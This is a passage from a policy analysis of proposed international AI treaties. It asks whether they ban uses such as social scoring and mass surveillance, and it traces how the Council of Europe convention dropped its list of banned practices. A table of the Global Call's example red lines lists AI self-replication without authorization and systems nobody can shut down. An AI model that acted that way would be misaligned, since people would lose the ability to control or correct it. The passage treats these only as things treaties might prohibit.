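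Villalobos and Maas suggest that the parent treaty should list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. A reluctant government would then have to attend the talks but could reject the result. The hybrid treaty they favour is a stronger remedy, because some of its detailed obligations wouldn't have to wait for a protocol. They say it could, among other things, "prohibit certain unacceptable types or uses of AI". The word "uses" could cover social scoring, and in a footnote they cite Article 5 of the EU AI Act as evidence of growing support for prohibitions.

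However, the red lines Villalobos and Maas suggest all concern highly advanced systems: those that can plan far ahead, those that may pursue the wrong goals, and those that people could very easily misuse. They don't say why they left out the practices in Article 5. They imagine the treaty might prescribe general responses to present harms such as unequal effects on different groups and the misuse of deepfakes. These responses would be closer to a general rights duty than to a use ban. Like the CIGI paper, they leave use bans for negotiators to take up later.

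A ban on social scoring would meet Villalobos and Maas's standard for detailed obligations fairly well. That standard depends on political will and technical certainty. Anyone can study existing scoring systems, whereas researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a system that plans ahead is dangerous. Political will is harder to judge, because governments have endorsed a sentence against social scoring at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, but a treaty obligation would commit them to much more.

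Villalobos and Maas want a broad treaty mainly to prevent rival ones. They imagine that the United States and its allies might agree on safety rules loose enough to preserve their lead, and that China might respond by leading a group of developing countries that wanted a share of the benefits and stricter measures against risk. A single convention could bring the two groups together. But neither rival treaty deals with surveillance or discrimination, so a compromise between them could be broad and still contain no use ban.

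They also argue that states should keep some obligations general while nobody knows what AI will be able to do, and fill in the details later. That makes sense for future models, but it's a weak reason to delay detailed rules on social scoring, which governments can already observe.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a public call rather than a draft treaty, names social scoring. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it, and the journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, or firm prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations".

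More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and by the end of July 2026 the campaign counted over 300, along with more than 90 organizations. The signatories include Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; the head of Reporters Without Borders; Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament; and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. PauseAI is also on the list, although its own treaty proposal mentions neither surveillance nor social scoring.

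The signatories didn't necessarily endorse a ban on social scoring, because the text they signed contains no specific prohibitions. The organizers give examples in a separate FAQ, which they warn may not reflect every signatory's view. They sort the examples into uses (what people do with AI) and behaviours (what an AI system itself does or can do). The World Economic Forum (2025) had made the same distinction that March.

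| Example prohibition | Organizers' category | Does it protect human rights? |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launches | Use | Only indirectly, by preventing nuclear war |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | Arguably, though the laws of war also apply |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | Yes |
| AI that poses as a human without disclosure | Use | Partly, by preventing deception |
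| AI-generated sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children | Use | Yes |
| Superhuman persuasion of large populations | Use | Partly, by protecting elections |
| Uncontrolled release of AI that can attack critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Only indirectly |
| AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Only indirectly |
| Self-replication without human authorization | Behaviour | Only indirectly |
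| Systems that nobody can shut down | Behaviour | Only indirectly |

The organizers' term "uses" therefore covers more than use bans. A treaty could set a red line on use by forbidding AI control of nuclear weapons, without protecting people under surveillance.

The campaign says it doesn't focus on endorsing any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It wants a future treaty to include a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent oversight body. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of the civil society group AI4NGO interprets the list as covering both uses and behaviours of AI. Such a treaty would combine use bans with catastrophic-risk rules, but the campaign offers no draft.

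The organizers' argument for a broad set of red lines only partly fits their examples. They call red lines the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. That is a good reason to ban AI help with biological weapons, but it applies less well to social scoring, which usually harms people inside one country, and the government responsible may not object. The organizers include social scoring because they believe states have already accepted a ban on it at UNESCO.

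### Surveillance as a design rule

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post written to support the campaign, shows how a drafter could turn a rights concern into a rule about how AI systems behave. It first proposes a ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, then proposes that developers make AI systems unable to carry out public surveillance at all. Under the second proposal, an AI agent would have to refuse to track a neighbour's movements, even if its user gave a harmless reason.

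A rule against models that can follow people would fit well into a treaty on frontier AI because, like most safety rules, it applies to developers before they release a model. The treaty's inspectors could test for this ability alongside their tests for help with biological weapons. But the rule would do little about states. A ministry that trains its own face recognition system wants it to follow people, and a rule that applied only to models above a compute threshold would not cover that system. If the rule applied to every system, it would also stop a search team from using AI to find a lost child on street cameras, unless the drafters wrote an exception.

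The post treats social scoring only as a use, which is probably right. A general model ranks people for a welfare office in much the same way as it ranks applicants for a scholarship. The difference is how the office uses the ranking, and a developer can't reliably build that difference into the model.

### Surveillance and social scoring in the 2026 follow-up

In the six months after the launch, the campaign held six workshops in five countries. Representatives of the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO took part in the series, together with researchers from frontier AI companies. The organizers report that the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop:

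- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

This list omits mass surveillance and social scoring, although both were still among the campaign's examples in July 2026. The organizers don't explain the difference. Diplomats may have avoided a subject that concerns their own police forces, or the participants may have cared more about other dangers. The list still includes children's safety and protection from manipulation, which are partly matters of rights, but the rights issues that remain mostly involve abuses that governments want to stop other people from committing.

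Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2026), a human rights organization, sees agreement on a different set of red lines. In July it wrote that international bodies and civil society broadly agree on the need for red lines on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and AI built to manipulate or exploit people. Only manipulation is clearly on both lists. Each side describes its red lines as a minimum that everyone should be able to accept, so the word "consensus" in a treaty proposal means little unless the reader knows who was consulted.

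The campaign's text called for an agreement to be in operation by the end of 2026. In its timetable, however, the campaign suggested only that by then the General Assembly might invite states to negotiate, or a group of ministers might announce talks.

### Drafts that start from human rights

Another way to combine the two agendas would be to add rules on catastrophic risk to a human rights convention. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich has published a draft convention that might serve as a base. More than 50 experts contributed to the text, and IEAI held a summit on AI and human rights with the ethics organization Globethics in July 2024. According to IEAI's *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024), the draft defines AI systems and data, sets out "prohibited use cases of AI", and covers areas of life that are crucial for human rights.

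The Munich draft goes further on use bans than the other proposals because it makes them part of the convention itself. The draft is not binding. IEAI described it as a way to start a debate and hoped to take it to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025.

In *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) start from rights because they consider existing AI rules fragmented, mostly Western and inconsistently enforced. They also object to treating AI only as a set of separate applications and human rights only as claims by individuals. An indigenous people, for example, may have a collective claim that no single member could bring. Kriebitz and Corrigan want the convention to cover the whole supply chain of AI and data, and to let people opt out, ask for an explanation and obtain a remedy.

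The draft's agenda covers a broad range of rights concerns. Its executive summary lists risks including reduced human autonomy, bias, threats to privacy, and difficulty in holding anybody accountable for harm, and it mentions large language models because they make these risks worse. Neither the summary nor IEAI's announcement mentions loss of control over AI, help with biological weapons or limits on training, though the articles themselves may still contain duties on these subjects. The draft would count as a combined text if an article restricted a model because of what it could do, before anybody had used it to violate a right.

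A rights convention could also cover catastrophic risk less directly. Human rights law gives states positive obligations, which are duties to act. The right to life requires them to protect people from foreseeable threats, which would include a pandemic engineered with AI. But a general duty to protect life wouldn't specify which models a government must stop or when, so it would be as vague about catastrophic risk as Miotti and Wasil's treaty is about fundamental rights.

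The Universal Convention, which Maral Niazi proposed through CIGI in 2024, might also combine use bans with catastrophic-risk rules, since Villalobos and Maas list it among proposals on extreme risks. Their brief description mentions no particular ban, so it doesn't show whether the convention would outlaw social scoring.

### How the wording on social scoring differs

Among the proposals that cover both use bans and catastrophic risk, only the Global Call supplies wording on social scoring. Neither the CIGI paper nor Villalobos and Maas propose a clause on it, and the descriptions of the Munich draft mention prohibited uses without naming social scoring. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which the Global Call campaign cites as its source, and the EU AI Act are useful comparisons.

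| Document | What it says about social scoring | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | "Prohibiting the use of AI systems for social scoring and mass surveillance" | An example that the campaign doesn't specifically endorse |
| *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* | The words "social scoring", in a list of unacceptable uses | An example |
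| GPD | Social scoring is one of several areas that need enforceable red lines | A demand to governments |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | AI systems "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance | Adopted by states, but not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Forbids scores that lead to disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting | Binding law in the EU |

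The campaign says that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted its example. They did adopt UNESCO's sentence, but its "should not" is advice rather than a prohibition. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* also overstates the sentence when it says UNESCO explicitly prohibited the practice. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, but China was, and China has programmes that it calls "social credit". Many of these are blacklists rather than scores, and China presumably doesn't regard them as social scoring. States that signed a treaty with the campaign's wording could disagree in the same way about what they had banned.

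The post suggests that drafters make red lines precise by first identifying a case that is clearly acceptable and one that is clearly not, then working through the cases in between until little doubt remains. For social scoring, a bank that lowers a customer's credit limit after missed payments might be clearly acceptable, while a railway that refuses tickets to people because they criticized the government online would be clearly unacceptable.

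A housing office might use AI to score applicants over several years and move a family down its waiting list. If the score fell because the parents had missed school meetings, the EU Act would probably forbid this, since school attendance has nothing to do with housing. If it fell because they had damaged their last flat, the data and the decision would both concern housing, and the Act's answer would depend on whether the penalty was proportionate. The campaign's wording doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so the office could deny doing any social scoring while a critic could apply the term to every such list.

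A treaty would also have to specify whether a ban covers companies as well as governments, since the campaign's example names neither. The post says that the EU Act prohibits "public social scoring", but this describes the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which applied only to public authorities. The final Act also covers companies, so it would apply to a private landlord using the same software.

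A drafter could combine the campaign's prohibition with the EU's conditions in an invented clause like this:

> No Party shall use, or permit any person to use, an AI system of any size to score people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting in which the data arose.

A treaty on frontier AI would need the words "of any size", because most scoring systems fall far below any compute threshold. Someone would also have to decide whether a penalty was disproportionate. In the EU, a regulator can investigate the housing office and a court can review the decision. CIGI's proposed adjudicator would hear disputes between states, as well as cases from places without adequate laws of their own. But its remit would be global AI risk and safety, which probably wouldn't cover a dispute over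 a housing list.

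## What happened to use bans in the Council of Europe's AI treaty?

The Council of Europe's AI treaty originally included a list of banned practices, such as social scoring, but the final text does not. Instead, each party assesses for itself whether it needs any bans. An interview-based study explains why the treaty became looser overall, but not specifically why the list was removed.

The Council of Europe is an organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries. The treaty is a useful comparison because governments bargained over its text, which they have not yet had to do with the frontier AI drafts. Human rights were also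 its main subject, so use bans had a better chance than they would have in a treaty about extinction.

### The bans in the zero draft

The list stood in Article 14 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The chair of the negotiating committee proposed this text in June 2022, before any government had agreed to it, so it shows where the talks started and not what states once accepted. Article 14 would have banned:

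- public authorities' use of AI with biometrics, such as faces or fingerprints, to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions;
- social scoring that determines access to essential services and leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from;
- other uses by public authorities for purposes that are incompatible with the core values of democratic societies.

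The social scoring clause uses nearly the same conditions as the EU AI Act but covers only essential services, which the draft doesn't define. It isn't limited to public authorities, so a private electricity company that refused to connect a household because of what the family had posted online would probably have broken the ban.

The biometric clause was badly drafted. Read literally, it would have stopped a border agency from matching travellers' faces to their passport photos at an automated gate, but allowed a shopping centre to scan every visitor. The last ban doesn't name a specific practice, so it is closer to a general duty to respect human rights.

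Article 13 covered systems that had not been listed in advance. It would have required each country's law to allow, as a last resort, a moratorium or ban on AI that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with an independent procedure for lifting it. Governments were to measure the risk using a method in an appendix, which contained only the words "Under development".

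### What changed by September 2024

Negotiators finished in March 2024, ministers adopted the treaty that May, and it opened for signature on 5 September.

| Subject | Zero draft, June 2022 | Final text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned for essential services, with conditions (Article 14) | No named ban |
| Biometric identification and emotion recognition | Banned for public authorities (Article 14) | No named ban |
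| Power to ban other systems | National law must provide it (Article 13) | Each party assesses whether it needs a ban (Article 16(4)) |
| Private companies | Same coverage as public authorities (Article 4) | Each party applies the treaty's duties or takes other measures (Article 3(1)) |
| National security | No general exemption | Parties need not apply the treaty (Article 3(2)) |
| National defence | Exempt (Article 4) | Exempt (Article 3(4)) |
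| Research and development | Covered (Articles 4 and 5) | Exempt, except for testing that could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 3(3)) |

The preamble still mentions surveillance, but neither the zero draft's wording nor the final wording forbids anything by itself. The zero draft's preamble expressed concern about "unrestricted mass surveillance", and the final one opposes the use of AI for repression through arbitrary or unlawful surveillance.

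### What Article 16(4) requires

Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a "moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Suppose a government scores parents and refuses childcare benefits to those with low scores. If it studies the system, decides that the system is compatible with human rights, and keeps using it, the government has complied with Article 16(4). If it instead found the system incompatible, it could still choose a measure short of a ban, although continuing unchanged would conflict with its general duty to respect rights.

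The treaty's duty to assess is weaker than Article 13 of the zero draft, because it doesn't require a country to have a law under which anybody could impose a ban. On a very literal reading, the duty doesn't apply until a party considers a use incompatible, so a government that never asked the question could never be in breach. International law should rule that reading out, because it requires states to interpret treaties in good faith.

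In its summary of the treaty, the Council of Europe lists a "possibility" for authorities to introduce bans or moratoria and calls these "red lines". That description is generous, because a government can ban social scoring, for example, without a treaty. Article 16(4) adds only an obligation to consider such measures.

A mother who lost her benefits would get more help from other parts of the treaty. If the system significantly affected her rights, the authorities would have to give her enough information to challenge the decision, and she could complain to a competent body. None of the frontier AI drafts includes these protections. However, she would be challenging only the decision in her own case, and the scoring could continue for everyone else.

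A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will monitor compliance and make recommendations. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on the treaty's slow progress, the Conference can't impose sanctions as a court might, but it could gradually develop shared expectations. It might agree that certain uses are always incompatible with human rights. This would bring back something like the original list as guidance.

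### Companies and national security

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports, based on interviews and press coverage, that the rules on companies caused one of the hardest disputes. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. Canada, Japan and Britain supported this position. EU officials wanted the treaty to cover all companies unless a state opted out.

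A party that doesn't apply the treaty's duties to companies must still address the risks companies create in some way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it must declare which approach it has chosen. Hoxtell calls this arrangement an opt-in and describes most private activity as exempt, which slightly overstates the gap.

The declarations on private companies differ, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. A company in France that ran a scoring system forbidden by the Act would therefore break EU law, and the treaty would add no ban of its own.

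The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. Hoxtell reports that US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, couldn't join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and the European Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way.

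An intelligence service that scans the faces in a protest march can plausibly claim to be protecting national security. Under the treaty's national security exemption, its government then doesn't have to make even the assessment in Article 16(4). The exemption comes with an understanding that such activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and Hoxtell credits civil society groups with securing that wording. Those obligations already existed, so the wording mainly prevents a government from citing the treaty as an excuse to ignore them.

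### What campaigners asked for in 2024

The most detailed demands for bans came late. Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) is dated 11 April, after negotiators had finished the draft but before ministers adopted it. Amnesty wanted the treaty to ban:

- facial recognition in public places;
- social scoring;
- predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crimes or offenders;
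- systems that sort people by biometric data;
- emotion recognition;
- risk assessment and profiling tools that violate the rights of migrants, refugees and asylum seekers.

This list goes further than the zero draft, which mentioned neither predictive policing nor migration. Amnesty called it "inadequate" to let each state decide whether it needed a ban, because it considered some technologies fundamentally incompatible with human rights.

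Amnesty International also wanted the treaty to bind private companies directly and to cover research and development. It wanted countries to justify each national security exception as lawful, necessary, proportionate and aimed at a legitimate goal, instead of having a blanket exemption. For defence, it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also objected to a clause for federal countries that bound the central government but only required it to inform states or provinces and encourage them to act. Local use matters a great deal for surveillance. Amnesty gave the example of the New York police, who used facial recognition to find a Black Lives Matter activist.

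Other groups had made similar demands earlier. In 2023, Access Now called for explicit bans on unacceptable uses, and AlgorithmWatch criticized the treatment of companies and national security, according to Hoxtell.

Hoxtell records no direct reply from negotiators to the demand for bans. The closest is a general defence of the treaty by the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, who argued that the rules had to be binding but leave states room to adapt them to their own laws. Governments were more specific about research. They feared that detailed rules would stifle innovation, and argued that the treaty should focus on the use of AI because harm to rights occurs there.

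Campaigners had little opportunity to argue their case. Governments excluded them from the drafting group and classified its documents, so organizations that attended the wider meetings couldn't easily consult their own members. Hoxtell still counts the requirement for impact assessments in Article 16 as a success for campaigners. But the zero draft already required governments to adopt a method for such assessments, so part of that success was keeping something the chair had proposed at the start.

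A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly, which advises the ministers, considered the criticism and proposed some improvements to the draft, according to the committee's rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May without a list of bans.

### Documented changes and attributed reasons

The drafts show that the bans disappeared, but not why. The reasons given in Hoxtell's study are based largely on anonymous interviews and concern the treaty's general design.

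| Reason | Whose reason it was | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| A less demanding treaty would attract more countries | The European Commission and many EU governments, with US support | The preference for general principles over specific rules |
| The AI Act would bind EU countries anyway | EU officials | Why the EU could accept a weaker text |
| Congress had not settled its approach to AI | US officials | Why the United States resisted rules that went beyond its existing law |

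Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the setting of the negotiation affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies.

It is reasonable to infer that the bans were removed to attract more signatories, since a named prohibition leaves governments less discretion than almost any other kind of clause. But the inference has some weak points. The dispute over companies can't explain the loss of the biometric ban, which applied only to public authorities. The United States was willing to bind public authorities, and its officials hoped the treaty would settle what democratic states should and should not do with AI.

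A conflict with EU law might explain that loss better. The AI Act lets police use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child, but the zero draft had no such exception. The Commission wanted to avoid contradictions between the treaty and the Act. That aim would explain narrowing or removing the biometric clause, but not removing the ban on social scoring. The Act also bans social scoring, and in more settings than the zero draft did.

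The clauses may also have been dropped for different reasons, or because the chair's wording was poor and nobody had time to fix it. The Hoxtell interviews don't establish which explanation is right.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The convention imposes no duties aimed at frontier models or catastrophic risk. It sets no compute threshold and doesn't require governments to test models for dangerous capabilities or to be able to shut them down. The Council of Europe describes the treaty as "technology-neutral", meaning that its duties don't depend on the kind of AI involved. Its "safe innovation" principle concerns supervised environments for developing and testing AI, not protection against disasters.

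Some of the general duties could still apply to a very capable model. If a health ministry wanted to use one to advise hospitals, it would have to assess the risks to human rights, including the right to life. But the ministry would be assessing its own use of the model, long after the developer had trained it.

The research exemption matters most here. Even if a company trained the world's largest model, the treaty would ordinarily not apply until the company made the model available or tested it in a way that could interfere with people's rights. Draft frontier AI treaties have the opposite gap, since they control training closely but largely ignore what governments do with the finished system. A country that joined both kinds of treaty would have duties at each stage, but neither treaty would ban social scoring.

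### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The treaty was not yet in force in late November 2026. By 23 October, 20 states and the EU had signed it, according to Overheid.nl. The states include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. China has not signed.

A signature doesn't bind a country to the treaty's detailed duties. For that it must ratify, which usually requires approval at home. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it has two:

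- The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.
- Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the treaty office's list for that month in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

The Council of Europe's November list, as of the 26th, shows no further action on the treaty. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so at least two of the three ratifications still needed must come from member states. Once all three have arrived, the treaty will enter into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. If the last arrived on 10 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

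Until then the Conference of the Parties can't begin work, and no government has to report to it. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, points out in Portfolio's report that signatories must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding agreement but so far mainly lets governments show that they support human rights in AI.

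### How far the case applies to frontier AI treaties

The negotiation shows that negotiators can drop use bans even from a human rights treaty, and even when the chair included them at the start. It doesn't show how many countries would have signed if the bans had stayed, so the idea that such bans make agreement harder remains an inference. Dropping them hasn't led to quick ratification.

The participants also differed from those a frontier AI treaty would need. China took no part, so the talks don't show what it would accept in exchange for limits on American models. EU governments could give up bans in the treaty because the AI Act would still protect their citizens. In a negotiation led by Washington and Beijing, most of the people affected would have no such law.

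Governments' resistance to rules on research is a more direct warning for people drafting frontier AI treaties. Compute caps and restrictions on training methods would regulate research and development, which these governments declined to do in any detail even in an agreement mostly about principles. But they were considering harm to rights, and might decide differently if they believed a training run could kill everyone.

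## Why do authors leave use bans out, and do their reasons hold?

The drafters explain why their narrow treaties concentrate on catastrophe, but none of their explanations addresses use bans specifically. Most justify putting superintelligence first, not leaving rights out. The best argument for a narrow treaty, which has to be inferred from what they say about other things, is that a halt to frontier training fails if the United States or China stays out, whereas a use ban protects people in every country that joins.

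### What the exclusion of systemic risks covers

Scholefield and colleagues explain their scope most plainly. They leave out systemic risks, such as global inequality, because the proposals they review are "not directly applicable" to those risks. A footnote refers readers to pages 110 to 148 of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by 96 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

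Those 39 pages are exactly the survey's section on systemic risks. It has six subsections, and the fifth is about privacy.

| Rights concern | Where the 2025 survey covers it | Within the cited pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, including mass surveillance | Systemic risks, from page 139 | Yes |
| Copyright | Systemic risks, from page 144 | Yes |
| Discrimination | Malfunctions, under "Bias", from page 92 | No |
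| Manipulation of public opinion | Malicious use, from page 67 | No |
| Social scoring | No subsection of its own | Unclear |

The privacy subsection describes AI that infers a person's race or medical conditions from other data, and AI that monitors people on video and logs their behaviour. It also calls for research on the risk of "enhanced mass surveillance". The exclusion therefore covers some rights but not all, and readers have to look up the footnote to learn this.

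A treaty drafter has little reason to follow these divisions. The survey sorts evidence and doesn't recommend specific policies. It files privacy under systemic risks because the harm comes from widespread use of general-purpose AI, but a secret police force that reads everyone's messages could also fit under malicious use. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the survey, criticizes the experts for not reflecting on how complete their lists of risks were or how they had chosen them. The lists can also change. In a foreword to the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw notes that the report reviews wider effects on human autonomy and the concentration of power.

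At least two of the eleven proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review address systemic risks, so the claim that the proposals don't apply to such risks is also only partly true. PauseAI would ban training on copyrighted material, and the last of the cited pages is all about copyright. The CIGI framework convention would commit its parties to sharing the benefits of AI, which is directly relevant to global inequality.

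The reason is sounder for state surveillance. Compute thresholds don't cover small models, so a treaty would need a separate clause. But Scholefield and colleagues could have added that clause to the treaty they go on to recommend. A review can fairly say little about a subject that earlier proposals neglect, but it would be circular to leave the subject out of a new treaty for the same reason.

### Dangers that humanity could survive

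Scher and colleagues rank the dangers of AI by severity. They group mass surveillance with economic disruption, war, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and say these may lead to unprecedented catastrophes but "humanity can probably survive them". They rank superintelligence above these because they think it would plausibly cause extinction.

They offer this as a reason to concentrate on superintelligence. It would also be a reason to leave out a use ban only if the ban made superintelligence harder to prevent, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on that. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. Suppose their agreement would remove that risk entirely, and that adding a ban on social scoring would make governments one percentage point less likely to sign. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is

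0.10 × 0.01 × 8 × 10⁹ = 8 million lives

A clause with that expected loss of life is hard to defend, especially since it would protect nobody if the treaty went unsigned. But if the ban won over hesitant governments and made signing one percentage point more likely, the same calculation would favour including it by the same 8 million lives. The severity argument therefore depends on whether a use ban would make signing more or less likely, which Scher and colleagues don't forecast.

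Survival is also a low standard. International law bans torture without exception, although torture has never threatened humanity's existence. Some harms that people survive are still very hard to undo. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, and the government fell anyway, partly because many of them were unwilling to fight for it. A government that used software to read messages and pick out dissidents would need far fewer staff, so fewer people could refuse. Scher and colleagues could answer that today's software isn't good enough to make a government permanent, and that their halt would keep it from improving much. That is plausible for the next few years, though nobody has tested it.

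They might also have hesitated to add use bans because they write that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", with superintelligence an exception because it is uniquely dangerous. However, that remark is about banning technologies, and a use ban leaves the technology itself available. For example, people could still unlock their phones with face recognition, but the police could not use it to identify everyone at a demonstration. Someone who dislikes broad technology bans should find this kind of rule easier to accept.

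### Whether a halt would reduce misuse

According to Scher and colleagues, a halt would be "an effective tool for addressing many other risks", among them mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI. They conclude that people who don't worry about misaligned AI may support a halt too. If a halt were also effective against surveillance, a separate ban on it might be unnecessary.

This argument works for misuse that requires better models than anyone has now. If no existing model can guide an amateur through making a new pathogen, a halt delays the arrival of one that can. But the agreement is also meant to preserve access to current AI, which is enough for much surveillance. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described tools that could follow a person across websites by their photographs or writing style. It said researchers had found no evidence of explicit privacy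 violations using general-purpose AI, but warned that privacy violations can stay hidden for a long time. The scale of abuse at that time was therefore uncertain.

The training limit would not even keep new models at the level of early 2025. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their proposed cap. If better algorithms keep cutting the necessary computation to a third each year, as they assume, a training run at the cap could match DeepSeek-R1 after t years, where

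4 / 3ᵗ = 1, so t = log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.3 years

That date passed in the spring of 2026. If the agreement took effect today, a government could get approval for a training run at the cap and produce a model at least as good as DeepSeek-R1. It could also download DeepSeek-R1 instead of training a model. The agreement's restrictions on research would slow further progress, but the methods that researchers have already published would remain available.

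Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), given at the AI safety research organization FAR.AI three months before the agreement came out, explains why the agreement restricts training and mostly leaves the use of models alone. He said one possible rule is to forbid large training runs but let people run existing models. This would work as long as nobody had trained a dangerous model; otherwise, the rule would have to draw the line elsewhere. By "dangerous" he meant capable of causing a catastrophe, but a journalist whose government uses a language model to find her sources might reasonably say that a dangerous model already exists.

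There is a good reason to leave use bans out, though. Scher and colleagues warn that controlling how people run models would require more invasive measures than controlling training. To catch surveillance, an inspector might have to see what a ministry was asking its model to do, and so might read the same private messages as the ministry. This is an argument against enforcing a use ban through chip inspections, but a country's courts and data protection authorities could enforce it instead, as they already do in the EU.

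### Verification and cost

In the same talk, Scher said that an ideal treaty prevents the thing its authors fear, lets countries check on one another and doesn't cost very much. He was speaking for himself, since his colleagues at MIRI had not reviewed his slides. He also didn't apply these criteria to use bans, so what follows extends his argument.

A ban on social scoring would not help prevent superintelligence, so the first criterion excludes it from a treaty with that single purpose. But the criterion only tests whether a provision serves the treaty's given purpose, so it cannot settle the dispute over whether that purpose should be wider.

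Verification is a more serious difficulty. Scher is confident that countries could monitor large-scale training because of the hardware it requires. By his rough estimate, three factories in the world make the main component of all AI chips. A single H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. A scoring program in a welfare office doesn't need hardware on that scale, so countries couldn't detect it in the same way.

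However, MIRI's proposed treaty includes at least one rule that is nearly as hard to check as a use ban. Scher called the ban on AI research one of the plan's weak points. He described its verification as a "kitchen sink approach" that tries many methods at once, and said he wasn't sure it would work. MIRI kept the ban because it thinks the treaty would fail without it, so it is evidently willing to include a rule that is hard to verify if it considers the rule necessary.

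Social scoring may be easier to detect than secret research, because it affects large numbers of people who can talk about it. If a railway refuses to sell tickets to thousands of people with low scores, some of them will complain to journalists or to relatives abroad. Covert surveillance is much harder to detect, since its targets may never find out.

Use bans also depend less on verification than a ban on superintelligence does. One country's secret superintelligence project would endanger every other country, so each needs proof that the others have stopped. A government that secretly scored its own citizens would not make the other parties less safe or give them a military reason to resume training. Human rights treaties rely mostly on reports and complaints, and although compliance is uneven, they don't collapse whenever a party cheats.

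An unverifiable clause could still give a government a pretext to leave the halt. It could accuse another government of secret scoring, and nobody could disprove the accusation. Drafters could reduce this risk by stating that a breach of the use ban doesn't release any party from the training limits.

Use bans would cost much less than the halt itself. To show how large an industry the treaty would restrict, Scher compared a market of about $10 billion for CFCs, the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The two figures measure different things, and he allowed for a wide margin of error, but stopping frontier training would clearly be very expensive. A ban on social scoring would cost most economies almost nothing. The burden would be political and would fall on the few governments that want to keep the practice.

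### Would governments refuse to sign?

An obvious explanation for the narrow drafts is that China, the United States or some other country would refuse a treaty with use bans. This is an inference. Scher and colleagues come closest to it in their main argument when they say that the strategic interests of the two leading countries "must be accommodated", but they don't connect this with human rights.

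Their other assumptions still make it a strong argument. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The treaty would therefore lose nearly all its value if a clause on social scoring kept China out, and China's citizens would gain nothing from the clause.

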